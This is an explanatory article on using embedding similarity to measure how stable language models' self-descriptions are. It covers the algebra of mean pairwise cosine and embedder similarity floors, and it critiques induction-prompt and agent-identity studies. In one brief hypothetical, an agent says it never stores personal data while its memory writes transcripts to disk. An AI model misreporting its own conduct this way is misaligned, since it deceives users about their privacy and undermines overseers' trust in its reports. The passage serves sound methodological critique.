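# Embedding similarity as a measure of the stability of AI self-descriptions

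## What does embedding similarity measure in repeated self-descriptions?

Embedding similarity measures how alike two texts are in meaning. A trained network turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the angle between two vectors is used to measure the difference between the texts. Researchers have applied this method to what large language models write about themselves. They ask a model the same question about its nature, states or identity many times, and take a high average similarity among the answers as a sign that the self-description is stable. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), for example, used embedding similarity in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* to compare how different models describe their own state.

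Researchers who study chatbots' self-reports need such a measure to find out first whether the reports are regular enough to study. A single answer can't show this, because it is only one of many the chatbot could have produced. In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, a study of chatbot answers about bird flu, Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026) argue that nobody can judge a model's accuracy from a single output if the output changes every time. In *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions*, Balani and Panda (2026) interpret a first-person report that hardly varies between trials as a fixed and repeatable output, and one that varies a great deal as closer to indecision about how to answer.

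Suppose a researcher opens ten fresh conversations with one model and asks in each, "How would you describe yourself?" The model has no record of the other conversations and picks its words partly at random, so the ten answers differ. One might begin "I'm an AI assistant built to help with writing and analysis", another "A language model, which is to say software that predicts text", and a third "I'd call myself a curious helper". The researcher wants to know how stable the answers are, meaning how far they make the same claims, whether or not those claims are true.

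Exact matching is not useful here because two free-text answers of a hundred words are almost never identical, so nearly every set would score zero. Counting shared words is not much better. Dalla Pria and colleagues note that two answers can express the same meaning in different words, or differ in substance while sharing most of their wording.

Some tasks produce outputs that can be sorted into groups of equivalents. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), a study of models that turn engineering requirements into logical formulas, ran each requirement five times, grouped the equivalent formulas, and calculated the share of the ten possible pairs that agreed. If the five formulas split into groups of three and two, four pairs agree and the score is 0.4. Self-descriptions rarely sort this way because two of them usually share some claims and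 differ on others, so comparing them requires a graded measure.

### How an embedder turns an answer into a vector

The embedder is the network that produces the vectors. It is separate from the model whose self-descriptions are being studied. Its vector for a text is called a sentence embedding, even when the text is several paragraphs long.

The current method comes from *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019). BERT, a leading language model at the time, judged how similar two sentences were by processing them together. Finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences therefore meant processing about 50 million pairs, which took about 65 hours. Reimers and Gurevych modified BERT to process each sentence separately and output one vector for it. By default, this vector is the average of the vectors BERT produces for each token (a word or piece of a word). Comparing the sentence vectors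 takes little computation, so the same search takes about five seconds.

Averaging BERT's token vectors without further training gives poor sentence embeddings, so Reimers and Gurevych trained the network on about a million labelled sentence pairs. Two copies of the network with the same weights each read one sentence of a pair. A small classifier was trained to predict from the two vectors and their difference whether the relation between the sentences was entailment, contradiction or neither. To test the embeddings, Reimers and Gurevych ranked sentence pairs by cosine similarity and compared the ranking with human ratings of relatedness on a scale from 0 to 5. Over seven test sets, the rank correlation averaged 0.55 for plain BERT averages and 0.75 for the basic trained version.

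An embedder is faster than BERT but can be less accurate because it computes each vector without access to the other text, while BERT can compare the two sentences word by word. Reimers and Gurevych also tested both designs on arguments about topics absent from the training data, where a pair counted as similar only if the claims and reasons matched. Sentence-BERT's rank correlation was about seven points lower than BERT's. A study of self-descriptions needs a similar comparison of claims.

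Later embedders keep the single vector and change the training. The usual recipe, according to *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026), is contrastive: training pulls similar texts together and pushes dissimilar ones apart, and newer embedders apply it to large language models in place of networks like BERT. Alibaba's embedder, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Embedding*, describe, takes its vector from the last layer of such a model, at a marker that closes the text. Google's, the subject of Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini Embedding 2*, averages over tokens much as Sentence-BERT did and then maps the result to 3,072 numbers. Both teams build cosine similarity into the training objective. For a query q, a matching passage p and a batch of non-matching passages p′, the loss in simplified form is

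loss = −log [ e^(cos(q,p)/τ) / ( e^(cos(q,p)/τ) + Σ e^(cos(q,p′)/τ) ) ]

where τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. Training lowers the loss by raising the cosine of the matching pair relative to the others. Two things follow. Adding the same amount to every cosine would leave this loss unchanged, so training fixes the order of pairs much more firmly than the level of any one figure. And the choice of training pairs settles what counts as alike. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write about 150 million pairs for search, translation matching, classification and general similarity. A researcher who feeds self-descriptions to such an embedder is counting on a general-purpose sense of likeness to carry over to accounts of what a speaker is.

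### From two vectors to one score

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. This is the same as scaling both vectors to length 1 and then taking their dot product (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024). The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus warn against using the measure blindly.

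Kulkarni (2026), in *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres*, works through a two-dimensional example with vectors chosen by hand. "Cancer therapy" is assigned (1, 0), "tumor treatment" (0.8, 0.6) and "weather forecast" (0, 1). All three vectors have length 1, so the dot product of any two equals the cosine of the angle between them. For the first two phrases, it is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8, which corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. For the first and third, it is 0. Making the second vector five times longer doesn't change its direction, so its cosines with the other two stay the same. Real embedders work the same way in hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

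Mean pairwise similarity is the average cosine over all pairs of answers in a set, and a set of n answers contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Kulkarni's three phrases form three pairs, with cosines of 0.8, 0 and 0.6 and a mean of 0.47. The ten self-descriptions form 45 pairs. Dalla Pria and colleagues collected 30 answers to each question, as did Balani and Panda, so each question has 435 pairs.

Some published figures use a different scale. Dalla Pria and colleagues add 1 to the mean cosine and halve the result, so perpendicular vectors score 0.5. The 0.93 they report for GPT-5 therefore corresponds to a mean cosine of about 0.86. Balani and Panda subtract the mean cosine from 1 and call the result instability.

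### What the average is made of

A short piece of algebra shows what the score responds to. Scale every vector to length 1, call the vectors e₁ to eₙ, and let m be their average. Multiplying out the squared length of the sum gives

|e₁ + … + eₙ|² = n + 2 × (sum of the cosines over all pairs)

because each vector's product with itself is 1 and every pair turns up twice. The left side equals n²|m|². Solving for the sum of cosines and dividing by the number of pairs gives

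mean pairwise similarity = (n|m|² − 1) / (n − 1).

The three phrases confirm it. Their average vector is (0.6, 0.533), with squared length 0.644, and (3 × 0.644 − 1)/2 is 0.47 again.

For a given number of answers, the score therefore depends only on the length of the average vector. Kulkarni notes that statisticians call this the mean resultant length and use it to measure how tightly a set of directions clusters. It is 1 when all the vectors point the same way and 0 when they cancel out. *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* (2023) gives a companion result for two sets of texts. The mean cosine between the members of one set and the members of the other is the dot product of the sets' average vectors.

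Whatever stays constant across the answers survives the averaging in full, while whatever varies partly cancels. To see how much this matters, split each of the ten vectors into a part along some fixed direction, the same for all ten, and a remainder at right angles to it. If the fixed part makes up a share s of each vector's squared length, then for any pair

cosine = s + (1 − s) × (cosine between the two remainders).

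If s = 0.6 and the remainders have nothing in common, every pair still scores 0.6. The formula gives the same score whether the fixed part comes from a shared claim, from the shared topic, or from a disclaimer, tone and length that the model repeats on every subject. Ordinary scores can be high. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports an average similarity of 0.821 among answers to the same prompt, based on 20 answers per prompt from 42 models. In some of its examples the similarity was superficial, as when many answers used the word "profound" in the opening sentence.

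Subtracting the average vector from each answer before comparing them does not give a usable measure of stability. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves that after this subtraction, the mean pairwise cosine of K vectors is exactly −1/(K − 1) if the remaining vectors have equal length. Under that condition, any ten answers would score −0.11, whether or not the self-descriptions were stable. The subtraction removes the claims the answers share along with their shared style.

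### What one average hides

Very different sets of answers can have the same mean similarity. Suppose five of the ten answers describe a tool with no inner life and the other five describe something with experiences of a kind. If the answers within each group are identical and every pair across the groups has a cosine of 0.4, there are 20 pairs within groups and 25 across, and the mean is (20 × 1 + 25 × 0.4)/45 = 0.67. Ten answers that all differ from one another have the same mean if every pair has a cosine of 0.67. In the first case the model has two incompatible self-descriptions and gives one or the other seemingly at random, while in the second it may have a single self-description that it words in ten ways.

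Only some variants of this measure distinguish the two sets. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a score that compares each answer with the normalised average vector instead of with the other answers. For vectors of length 1, that score equals |m|, so it is the same for both sets. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, define the consistency of repeated identity answers as the share of pairs whose similarity reaches a chosen threshold, and this measure does distinguish the two sets.

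| Summary of the 45 pairs | Two camps of five | Ten answers equally alike |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise similarity | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| The same, rescaled as by Dalla Pria and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Mean cosine to the average vector | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Share of pairs at 0.7 or above | 0.44 | 0 |
| Share of pairs at 0.6 or above | 0.44 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of the pairs | 0.30 | 0 |

The figures are calculated from invented answers. They also show the weakness of a threshold, because lowering it from 0.7 to 0.6 takes the second set from no agreement to complete agreement. A plot of the 45 cosines is safer, since the two camps appear as separate clusters.

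*Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) reports an experiment in which a DeepSeek model answered the same 44 questions about one scientific paper in eight fresh runs. The mean similarity across the 28 pairs of runs was 0.664, almost the same as in the invented case, and the paper notes that this average hides a clear pattern. Questions that asked for description, such as what data a study had used, averaged 0.750, while a demand for justification was associated with a mean drop of 0.199. A study of self-descriptions that pools "What are you?" with "Why do you think so?" could easily hide the same difference.

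### Stability, accuracy, sincerity and inner states

Embedding similarity measures stability only indirectly. Balani and Panda note that cosine similarity in their own results captures closeness in the embedding space, not logical equivalence between claims. Even if it tracked shared claims perfectly, a high score would not show that the claims are true.

Perrier and Bennett give the example of an agent that is asked whether it is privacy-focused and answers "Yes, I never store personal data" while its memory module writes raw transcripts of the conversation to disk. If the agent repeated that false answer word for word ten times, it would get a perfect similarity score of 1. Ten accurate answers to "How would you describe yourself?" might score low because each mentions a different fact, about training, memory or purpose. A high score is therefore not necessary for accuracy on a question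 this open, although *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* calls it necessary but not sufficient for accurate reasoning.

When a question has a correct answer, agreement among repeated answers is some evidence of accuracy. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) includes plots of 30 sampled answers to each of four test questions, in which the correct answers tend to be close together and the incorrect ones scattered. Four questions are only an illustration, and the tests had an answer key, which doesn't exist for most claims a model might make about its own states.

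Embedding similarity also doesn't measure sincerity. If an operator instructs the model before a conversation to present itself as a contented helper with a certain name, ten answers will agree on the contentment and the name regardless of what else happens in the network. Perrier and Bennett distinguish more generally between "talking like a stable self" and "being organized like one". An agent may correctly state its name, role and constraints whenever asked, yet still choose its actions at moments when those constraints are not all present in the text it is processing.

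The similarity score is least informative about inner states. According to Balani and Panda, Comşa and Shanahan argued in 2025 that a self-report counts as introspective only if the state it describes helps cause it. Comparing outputs gives no information about what caused them. A model could give the same ten answers because it memorized a sentence in training or because it accurately reported a persisting internal state.

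The ten conversations share no memory, so the answers are ten draws from one distribution, which depends partly on the researcher's settings. The most important setting is temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. Balani and Panda set it to 0.7, while Dalla Pria and colleagues used the default of 1.0. At a temperature near zero, a model tends to return almost the same text every time, so its answers to nearly any question, including one about itself, will have similarity scores close to 1.

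## How have researchers applied it to AI self-descriptions?

Few published studies apply embedding similarity to self-descriptions, and they use it for different purposes. Some researchers measure how similar one model's self-descriptions are to each other. In Experiment 3 of *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt tested whether different models describe themselves in similar ways.

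### Five adjectives from seven models

The seven models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet and 4 Opus, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash. In the main condition, the researchers began each conversation with an induction prompt, a text that directs the model's attention to its own processing. The prompt introduced a "self-referential feedback loop" and instructed the model to focus on focus itself, stay with the present state, feed its output back into its input and remain disciplined. After the model responded, the researchers asked it to describe "any current state" in exactly five English adjectives, with no commentary. In one example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered alert, recursive, present, attentive and self-referential.

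The experiment had three control conditions. In the history condition, the model received a similarly structured prompt to write a history of the Roman Empire. In the conceptual condition, it received a prompt to generate ideas about consciousness as a concept. In the zero-shot condition, it received the request for adjectives without any induction.

Berg and colleagues planned to collect 20 answers per model in each condition. They embedded each list of adjectives with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and calculated the mean pairwise similarity within each condition. The table gives their results and two word counts from the sample answers in their appendix, which contains one list per model and condition.

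| Condition | Mean similarity | Pairs | Sample adjectives that repeat a word stem from the induction | Adjectives in common, average pair of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-referential | 0.657 | 9,591 | 14 of 35 | 1.5 |
| History | 0.628 | 8,646 | 17 of 35 | 1.8 |
| Conceptual | 0.587 | 10,731 | 1 of 35 | 1.4 |
| Zero-shot | 0.603 | 12,720 | no induction | 1.8 |

The self-referential lists were the most alike, but the gaps are small. Cosines of 0.657 and 0.628 correspond to angles of about 49 and 51 degrees. Berg and colleagues report all three gaps as highly significant, using a test that treats overlapping pairs as independent.

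The five-adjective format has the advantage of excluding disclaimers, explanations and differences in length, but the finding may not carry over to free-text self-descriptions. In their Experiment 1, Berg and colleagues asked the same models an open question about subjective experience, and they describe the denials in the control conditions as "nearly identical" scripts. If they had embedded those full answers, the controls might well have formed the tighter clusters.

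### A shared state or a shared prompt?

Berg and colleagues interpret the result as possible evidence of an attractor state, a stable internal configuration that different models settle into under similar conditions. They argue that because GPT, Claude and Gemini models had different training data, architectures and fine-tuning, their answers to an odd and underspecified request should have diverged. If the models were only playing a role that suited the context, each family should have produced its own kind of description. Berg and colleagues connect this with Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, which reports that when Anthropic left two copies of the model to talk freely, the word "consciousness" came up in every trial, and nearly all the conversations ended in what the card calls a "spiritual bliss attractor state".

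A simpler explanation is that the induction prompt supplied the vocabulary. It contains the words "self-referential", "loop", "focus", "present" and "disciplined", and 14 of the 35 sample adjectives repeat one of those stems. Six of the seven models answered "present". Another ten adjectives, bringing the total to 24, are "attentive" and "concentrated", which are close to "focused", or "recursive", which describes a feedback loop. The history prompt also contains words the models could reuse, such as "informative" and "disciplined", and the history lists had the second-highest similarity.

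Copying alone doesn't explain the ranking. The sample history lists repeat more of their prompt than the self-referential lists do, yet the history condition has a lower mean. The conceptual prompt told models to remain disciplined, but none of its sample lists contains that word. A better explanation is that the induction supplied a narrow topic. Nearly all the self-referential adjectives concern attention or recursion, so even different words are close in meaning. The history lists mix words for the model's conduct ("focused") with words for the text it had been writing ("chronological"), which an embedding model would place further apart.

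The samples also weaken the argument that independently trained models should diverge. In the zero-shot condition, which had no induction to copy from, all seven models called themselves "analytical" and six called themselves "responsive". Pairs of models shared slightly more adjectives on average in this condition than in the self-referential one. The sample is small, with only seven lists per condition, which Berg and colleagues chose as representative. But it shows that models from three companies can converge on the same self-description without entering any special state. *Artificial Hivemind* likewise reports high similarity across models on ordinary open-ended questions.

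The conceptual control doesn't rule out the simpler explanation either, that a prompt about focus and loops leads to adjectives about focus and loops. Berg and colleagues argue that priming a model with ideas about consciousness was not enough to produce their effects, but this only addresses the possibility that any talk of consciousness would make the answers converge.

Berg and colleagues could run a better test with prompts they already have. For Experiment 1, they wrote five versions of the induction and checked that each one produced claims of experience. One version, about noticing and awareness, contains none of the words "focus", "present", "disciplined" or "recursive". If models still chose those adjectives after that version, it would support the attractor reading. If they switched to "aware" and "reflective", which echo the new wording, the prompt would be the more likely source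 of the adjectives.

### Pairs from the same model

The averages in Experiment 3 measure agreement within each model as well as between models. The pair counts equal the number of all possible pairs among 139, 132, 147 and 160 answers, which includes pairs from the same model. Seven models with 20 answers each would give 140 answers and 9,730 pairs, of which 1,330, or about 14 percent, would join two answers from the same model. Two of the four answer totals are higher than 140.

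Same-model pairs are unlikely to account for the whole result. To produce the 0.029 gap over the history condition by themselves, they would have to average about 0.21 higher in the self-referential condition than in the history condition. They may instead have narrowed the gap. Berg and colleagues plotted the vectors in two dimensions and describe the control answers as scattered in model-specific groups. If each model repeated itself in the controls, its same-model pairs raised the control averages, and the difference in agreement between models was larger than the published gap.

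*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), a study of how varied models' answers are in different languages, avoids this ambiguity by reporting the two kinds of similarity separately. Intra-model similarity is the mean pairwise similarity of one model's answers to one prompt. Inter-model similarity is the mean over all 2,500 cross-model pairs of answers, with 50 answers from each of two models. The study also includes a measure that needs no embedder, the number of four-character sequences two answers share divided by the number that occur in either. Applied to the adjective lists, inter-model similarity would show whether different models give similar lists, and the character measure would show how much of that similarity comes from repeated words.

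### Replies and follow-ups

Later researchers have reused the induction prompt, but to test other parts of the original work. Balani and Panda gave it to a Gemini model and found that the model's reports of experience varied more between trials than its answers to philosophical questions. This doesn't contradict Experiment 3, because a model's answers can vary a good deal between trials while staying within the same range of words as other models' answers.

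*No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) responds to models' claims of experience. The study used about 50 questions on consciousness and subjective experience to test open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) from the Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS families, ranging from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. It checked the answers against classifiers trained on the models' internal activations and found that the models consistently deny being sentient. Berg and colleagues obtained most of their positive results on larger commercial models, so both findings may be right.

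The same study also used one of Berg and colleagues' induction texts. Each model wrote one continuation of the text, which the researchers placed before every question, whereas in the original experiments the model wrote a new continuation in each trial. Reusing the continuation removes one source of variation, so the answers should be more alike even if the model's self-description is no more stable.

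*When Models Examine Themselves* (Dadfar, 2026) comes closest to an induction without suggested vocabulary. Dadfar told models to make 1,000 numbered observations of what happens when they process the question "what are you?", to invent words for whatever they found, and to finish with a single word or none. In 145 runs, Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Thinking produced overlapping vocabulary, including "shimmer", "resonance", "pulse" and "loop". None of these words was in the prompt, which gives some support to the idea that models converge without being given the vocabulary. The overlap could still come from similar training data, since people often use such terms to write about introspection. It was also limited, as Qwen 2.5-32B, a smaller model in the same study, tended to use "mirror" and "expand".

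Dadfar also found that self-descriptions depend heavily on how the prompt is framed. A second version of the prompt told the model that it was "statistical pattern-matching with no interiority", and some runs ended on the word "nothing" or "absence". In experiments on Llama 3.1, changing the framing altered the amount of introspective vocabulary by 1.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.59 for adding a vector associated with introspection directly to the network's activations. Dadfar counted words instead of embedding answers, but if one sentence in the prompt can change the self-description this much, high similarity scores among answers to one prompt may reflect the prompt more than the model.

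### Scores for an agent's identity

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, study the self-descriptions of language model agents, which are language models with added instructions and often memory and tools. For each experiment, a model wrote a profile of an agent, such as "EcoUrban Architect", with a name, a role and constraints. GPT-4o-mini then acted as that agent. Its self-descriptions can therefore be compared with the profile, whereas answers to "What are you?" usually have no such reference.

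Perrier and Bennett define five scores. Four of them (identifiability, consistency, persistence and recovery) use a distance d, which they calculated in their experiments from the cosine similarity of embeddings produced by OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. In the examples below, d is 1 minus the cosine similarity.

Identifiability measures whether the agent states the identity it has received. The researcher starts N copies of the agent from the same prompt, asks each for its name and role, and compares the answers with a set of reference descriptions:

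identifiability = the largest share of the N answers that lie within distance δ of any one reference

Consistency measures whether the agent gives similar answers to paraphrases of a question. For each question, it is the share of answer pairs with a distance of at most δ_c. The final score is the average over all questions.

Both scores depend on thresholds that the definitions don't specify, and a small change in a threshold can move a score from 0 to 1, as it did for the invented set of ten equally similar answers. This makes the published results hard to interpret, because all the scores in the main table are 0 or 1. Identifiability was 0 in all five experiments. Perrier and Bennett describe this as a persistent failure to state the defined name and role, though they add that a less strict version of the score might give different results. Consistency was 1 in four experiments and 0 in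 the one that tested it most directly. That experiment used paraphrased factual questions, and the paper's example is asking for the capital of France in two ways. A score of 0 means that no pair of answers fell within the threshold. It seems more likely that the answers agreed in substance but differed in wording by more than δ_c allowed than that GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself every time.

### Why the persistence score can mislead

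Persistence is supposed to show whether an agent keeps its identity from one session to the next. In each of D sessions the agent summarises who it is and what it is trying to do. Calling these summaries F₁ to F_D, the score is

persistence = average over t of max(0, 1 − d(Fₜ, Fₜ₊₁) / (d_max + ε))

where d_max is the largest distance between any two of the summaries and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The average runs over the D − 1 pairs of consecutive sessions.

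Dividing by d_max removes information that a researcher needs, which is how large the distances are. Suppose three summaries are almost identical, so that every pair has a cosine of 0.98 and a distance of 0.02. The largest distance is then also 0.02, so each fraction is 0.02/(0.02 + ε), which is close to 1, and the score is close to 0. Three unrelated summaries with equal distances of 0.9 would get nearly the same score.

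The persistence score can also be high when an agent's self-description drifts. If the summary's vector turns by 9 degrees in the same direction from each session to the next, consecutive summaries have a distance of 1 − cos 9°, or 0.012, and the persistence score is about 0.99. By the eleventh session, however, the summary's vector is perpendicular to the first one, with a cosine of 0 and a distance of 1.

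The formula gives a score of exactly 1 only if every summary has the same embedding as the next. Perrier and Bennett report a persistence of 1 in three of their five experiments. The agent may have repeated its summary word for word, or the table may contain rounded values or values from a different calculation. The zeros in the other two experiments are also hard to interpret because the formula gives a score near 0 for small differences as well as large ones. Dividing by a distance fixed in advance or reporting the distances themselves would avoid the problem.

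### What the drift experiments found

The drift measurements in *Agent Identity Evals* are more informative because they show distances directly. Perrier and Bennett tracked how far the agent's self-description moved from its starting point while the agent talked with a second model. In the first experiment, the distance stayed low until it jumped at around turn 11, then settled at the higher level. In the second experiment, with tools switched on, the distance rose and fell more sharply.

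Perrier and Bennett also tracked individual attributes from the agent's profile. By turn 6 of the first experiment, the role, version and confidence threshold had drifted considerably, while the directive and the catchphrase had stayed fairly stable. In the third experiment, the drift was more even across attributes. They conclude that different parts of an agent's identity can change at different rates, which a single similarity score for the whole description would hide.

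These curves lack a baseline for ordinary variation. Two fresh copies of the agent would describe themselves in somewhat different words even at turn 1, and without the distance between those descriptions, it is hard to say how much of the later movement is drift. As the conversation grows, the agent might also describe the same role in terms of the task it has just been discussing, and the new topic would change the embedding.

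The scores also had no simple relation to how well the agents did on the planning tasks that followed the identity tests. In one experiment, agents had perfect persistence with and without a memory that retrieved material from the previous session, but their plans were better without the memory. Agents with an identifiability of 0 sometimes planned well, particularly when they had tools.

### The 2026 definition

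*Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, March 2026) still defines consistency as the share of answer pairs that pass a threshold, but the answers now come from N independent runs of one identity question with the same setup. The 2025 score used paraphrases of the question, so it mixed variation from the model's random choice of words with variation from its sensitivity to phrasing. The new score isolates the variation from word choice by keeping the question constant. The definition gives no value for the threshold, and the paper contains no experiment that uses the score.

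The larger change is that the other four scores (identifiability, continuity, persistence and recovery) no longer use the agent's statements about itself. Perrier and Bennett calculate them from logs of which parts of the identity, such as a role or a privacy rule, are active in the system at each step. Persistence now has a weak form, the share of time windows in which every part is active at some point, and a strong form, the share in which all the parts are active at once. Neither is divided by the largest observed distance, so the problem with the 2025 score disappears. Only consistency still measures what the agent says, and Perrier and Bennett present it as purely behavioural.

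*The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025), a conceptual framework for judging whether an AI system remains the same interlocutor over time, distinguishes semantic stability from stylistic stability. Semantic stability means keeping the same positions on facts and values, and stylistic stability means keeping a recognisable register and tone. None of the scores above captures this distinction, though a system could have either kind of stability without the other. In one of Natangelo's examples, a model states that vaccines do not cause autism and, three turns later, tells a user who disagrees that they may be right. Its tone could be the same throughout. The framework sets no protocol or threshold, but it implies that researchers would need to measure the two kinds of stability separately, which a single cosine between whole answers cannot do.

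### The designs compared

The studies differ most in their baselines. Berg and colleagues can say that one prompt produced more similar answers than another. Balani and Panda can compare a model's self-reports with its answers on other subjects. The 2025 agent scores measure how similar an agent is to its own profile or earlier answers, but not how similar two unrelated agents would be.

| Study | Question | Repetitions | Embedder | Baseline | Human check |
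|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berg and colleagues, Experiment 3 | Five adjectives for "any current state" | 20 planned per model and condition, seven models | text-embedding-3-large | History, conceptual and zero-shot prompts | None reported |
| Perrier and Bennett, 2025 | Name, role, goals; paraphrased factual questions | Typically 30 to 50 trials per condition | text-embedding-ada-002 | The agent's profile or earlier answers | None reported; GPT-4o-mini as evaluator |
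| Perrier and Bennett, 2026 | Any question about identity | N, left open | Any; definition only | None, only a threshold | None; no experiment |
| Balani and Panda | Four questions about experience, after the induction | 30 per question, one model family | Sentence-BERT | Philosophical and verifiable questions | None reported |

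## How do shared disclaimers, register and length raise the score?

Most of the studies above embedded whole answers, so their scores also reflect whatever the answers have in common besides their claims. Part of that similarity comes from the embedder and would appear between almost any two texts. The rest arises because chat assistants repeat stock disclaimers, keep the same tone and layout whatever the subject, reuse words from the question, and often give answers of similar length.

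### The floor under unrelated texts

Many embedders crowd their vectors into a narrow cone around one common direction, so the average cosine between unrelated texts is well above 0. It would be close to 0 if the vectors were spread evenly in all directions. The higher average is a floor for the score, because even a set of answers with nothing in common would score about that much.

Liu and Shu (2026) measured the floor for three embedders in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, using random pairs of comments from two political Reddit forums and random pairs of answers from eight Stack Exchange sites. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, using sentences from scientific abstracts and from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. They report average distances, so the table shows 1 minus each distance.

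| Embedder | Reddit comments | Stack Exchange answers | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3, token average | 0.92 | 0.93 | |
| E5 large | | | about 0.8 |
| BGE base | 0.52 | 0.48 | |
| BGE large | | | about 0.4 |
| all-mpnet | 0.11 | 0.02 | about 0.2 |

DeBERTa-v3 was not trained to compare sentences, so its high floor fits the poor results Reimers and Gurevych got from plain BERT averages. E5 and BGE were trained to do this, but their floors are also high. Some of the similarity also comes from the texts, since people on two political forums write about many of the same things.

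When random pairs of texts already score high, differences in meaning can change the score only slightly. Under DeBERTa, an average random pair of Reddit comments scores 0.92, only 0.08 below two identical comments. Liu and Shu also split the average similarity of the comments into contributions from perpendicular directions, and found that a single direction supplied 99.9 percent of it under DeBERTa, 99.4 percent under BGE and 94.4 percent under all-mpnet.

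Floors can differ so much because contrastive training mainly determines how pairs rank by cosine, not how high their cosines are. The constant τ in the training loss also matters. Tacheny (2026) notes in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* that E5's developers set it to 0.01, so a matching pair whose cosine is only 0.05 higher than a non-matching pair's has a term in the loss about 150 times as large. Training can therefore separate the pairs while both cosines stay high.

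Tacheny compared six embedders on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, with the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The embedders ranked the pairs about equally well, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.86, but pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of about 0.76 for one embedder and 0.19 for another. People rated 24.5 percent of the pairs at 0.8 or above, while the share with a cosine of at least 0.8 ranged from 17.5 percent with all-mpnet to 84.5 percent with GTE base.

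This is a serious problem for any score with a fixed threshold, such as Perrier and Bennett's consistency, because the same ten answers could pass or fail depending on the embedder. It matters less when comparing two conditions under one embedder, since the floor is much the same for both. The figures above don't cover text-embedding-3-large, which Berg and colleagues used, so they don't show how far that model's 0.657 lies above the floor.

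### Why cosine values can be arbitrary

Steck and colleagues show that in some models, cosine similarities have no fixed value even when training fully determines the model's predictions.

Their example is a recommender system, which gives each user and each item a vector and uses their dot product to predict whether the user will want the item. Training fixes the dot products but can leave the vectors free to change. Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0, and a user has the vector (3, 1). The user's dot products with the items are 4 and 2. If we multiply the first number in every item vector by 3 and divide the first number in every user vector by 3, the items become (3, 1) and (3, −1) and the user becomes (1, 1). The dot products are still 4 and 2, but the cosine between the items rises from 0 to 0.8.

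Whether the vectors can be rescaled in this way depends on the model's regularisation, a penalty in training that discourages large numbers. If the penalty applies to the product of the user and item vectors, every rescaled version is an equally good solution, and in an extreme case one of them gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0. In a simulation by Steck and colleagues with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups, three permissible rescalings gave the items very different similarities. The cosines are unique if the penalty applies to the two sets of vectors separately, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are then the best measure of similarity.

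The proof covers only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, but they don't demonstrate this. Their argument is also weaker for sentence embedders than for recommenders, because one of their proposed remedies is to train on cosine similarity directly, and the developers of the Qwen3 and Gemini embedders do that. With this training, rescaling one coordinate would change the cosines and so, in general, the training loss. The measured floors are better evidence for caution here, because they show that cosine levels depend on the choice of embedder without relying on a proof about a different kind of model.

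### How a disclaimer adds to the score

An idealised model shows how much a stock disclaimer could add. Suppose every answer consists of the same disclaimer and a claim, and that the answer's vector is a weighted sum of the two:

answer = p × disclaimer + (1 − p) × claim

The disclaimer and claim vectors have length 1, and p is the disclaimer's share. Assume also that the disclaimer is perpendicular to every claim, and that the claims in two different answers have a cosine of r. The dot product of two answers is then p² + (1 − p)²r, and each answer has a squared length of p² + (1 − p)², so

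cosine = (p² + (1 − p)²r) / (p² + (1 − p)²).

| Disclaimer's share p | Claims mostly different (r = 0.2) | Claims mostly alike (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

These figures illustrate the formula and are not measurements. Because the formula squares the shares, a disclaimer has little effect unless it is long. A disclaimer with a share of 0.75 accounts for nine tenths of the vector's squared length, and the score then barely responds to the claims. Going from mostly different claims to mostly similar ones raises the score by 0.60 without a disclaimer, but by only 0.06 with one at a share of 0.75.

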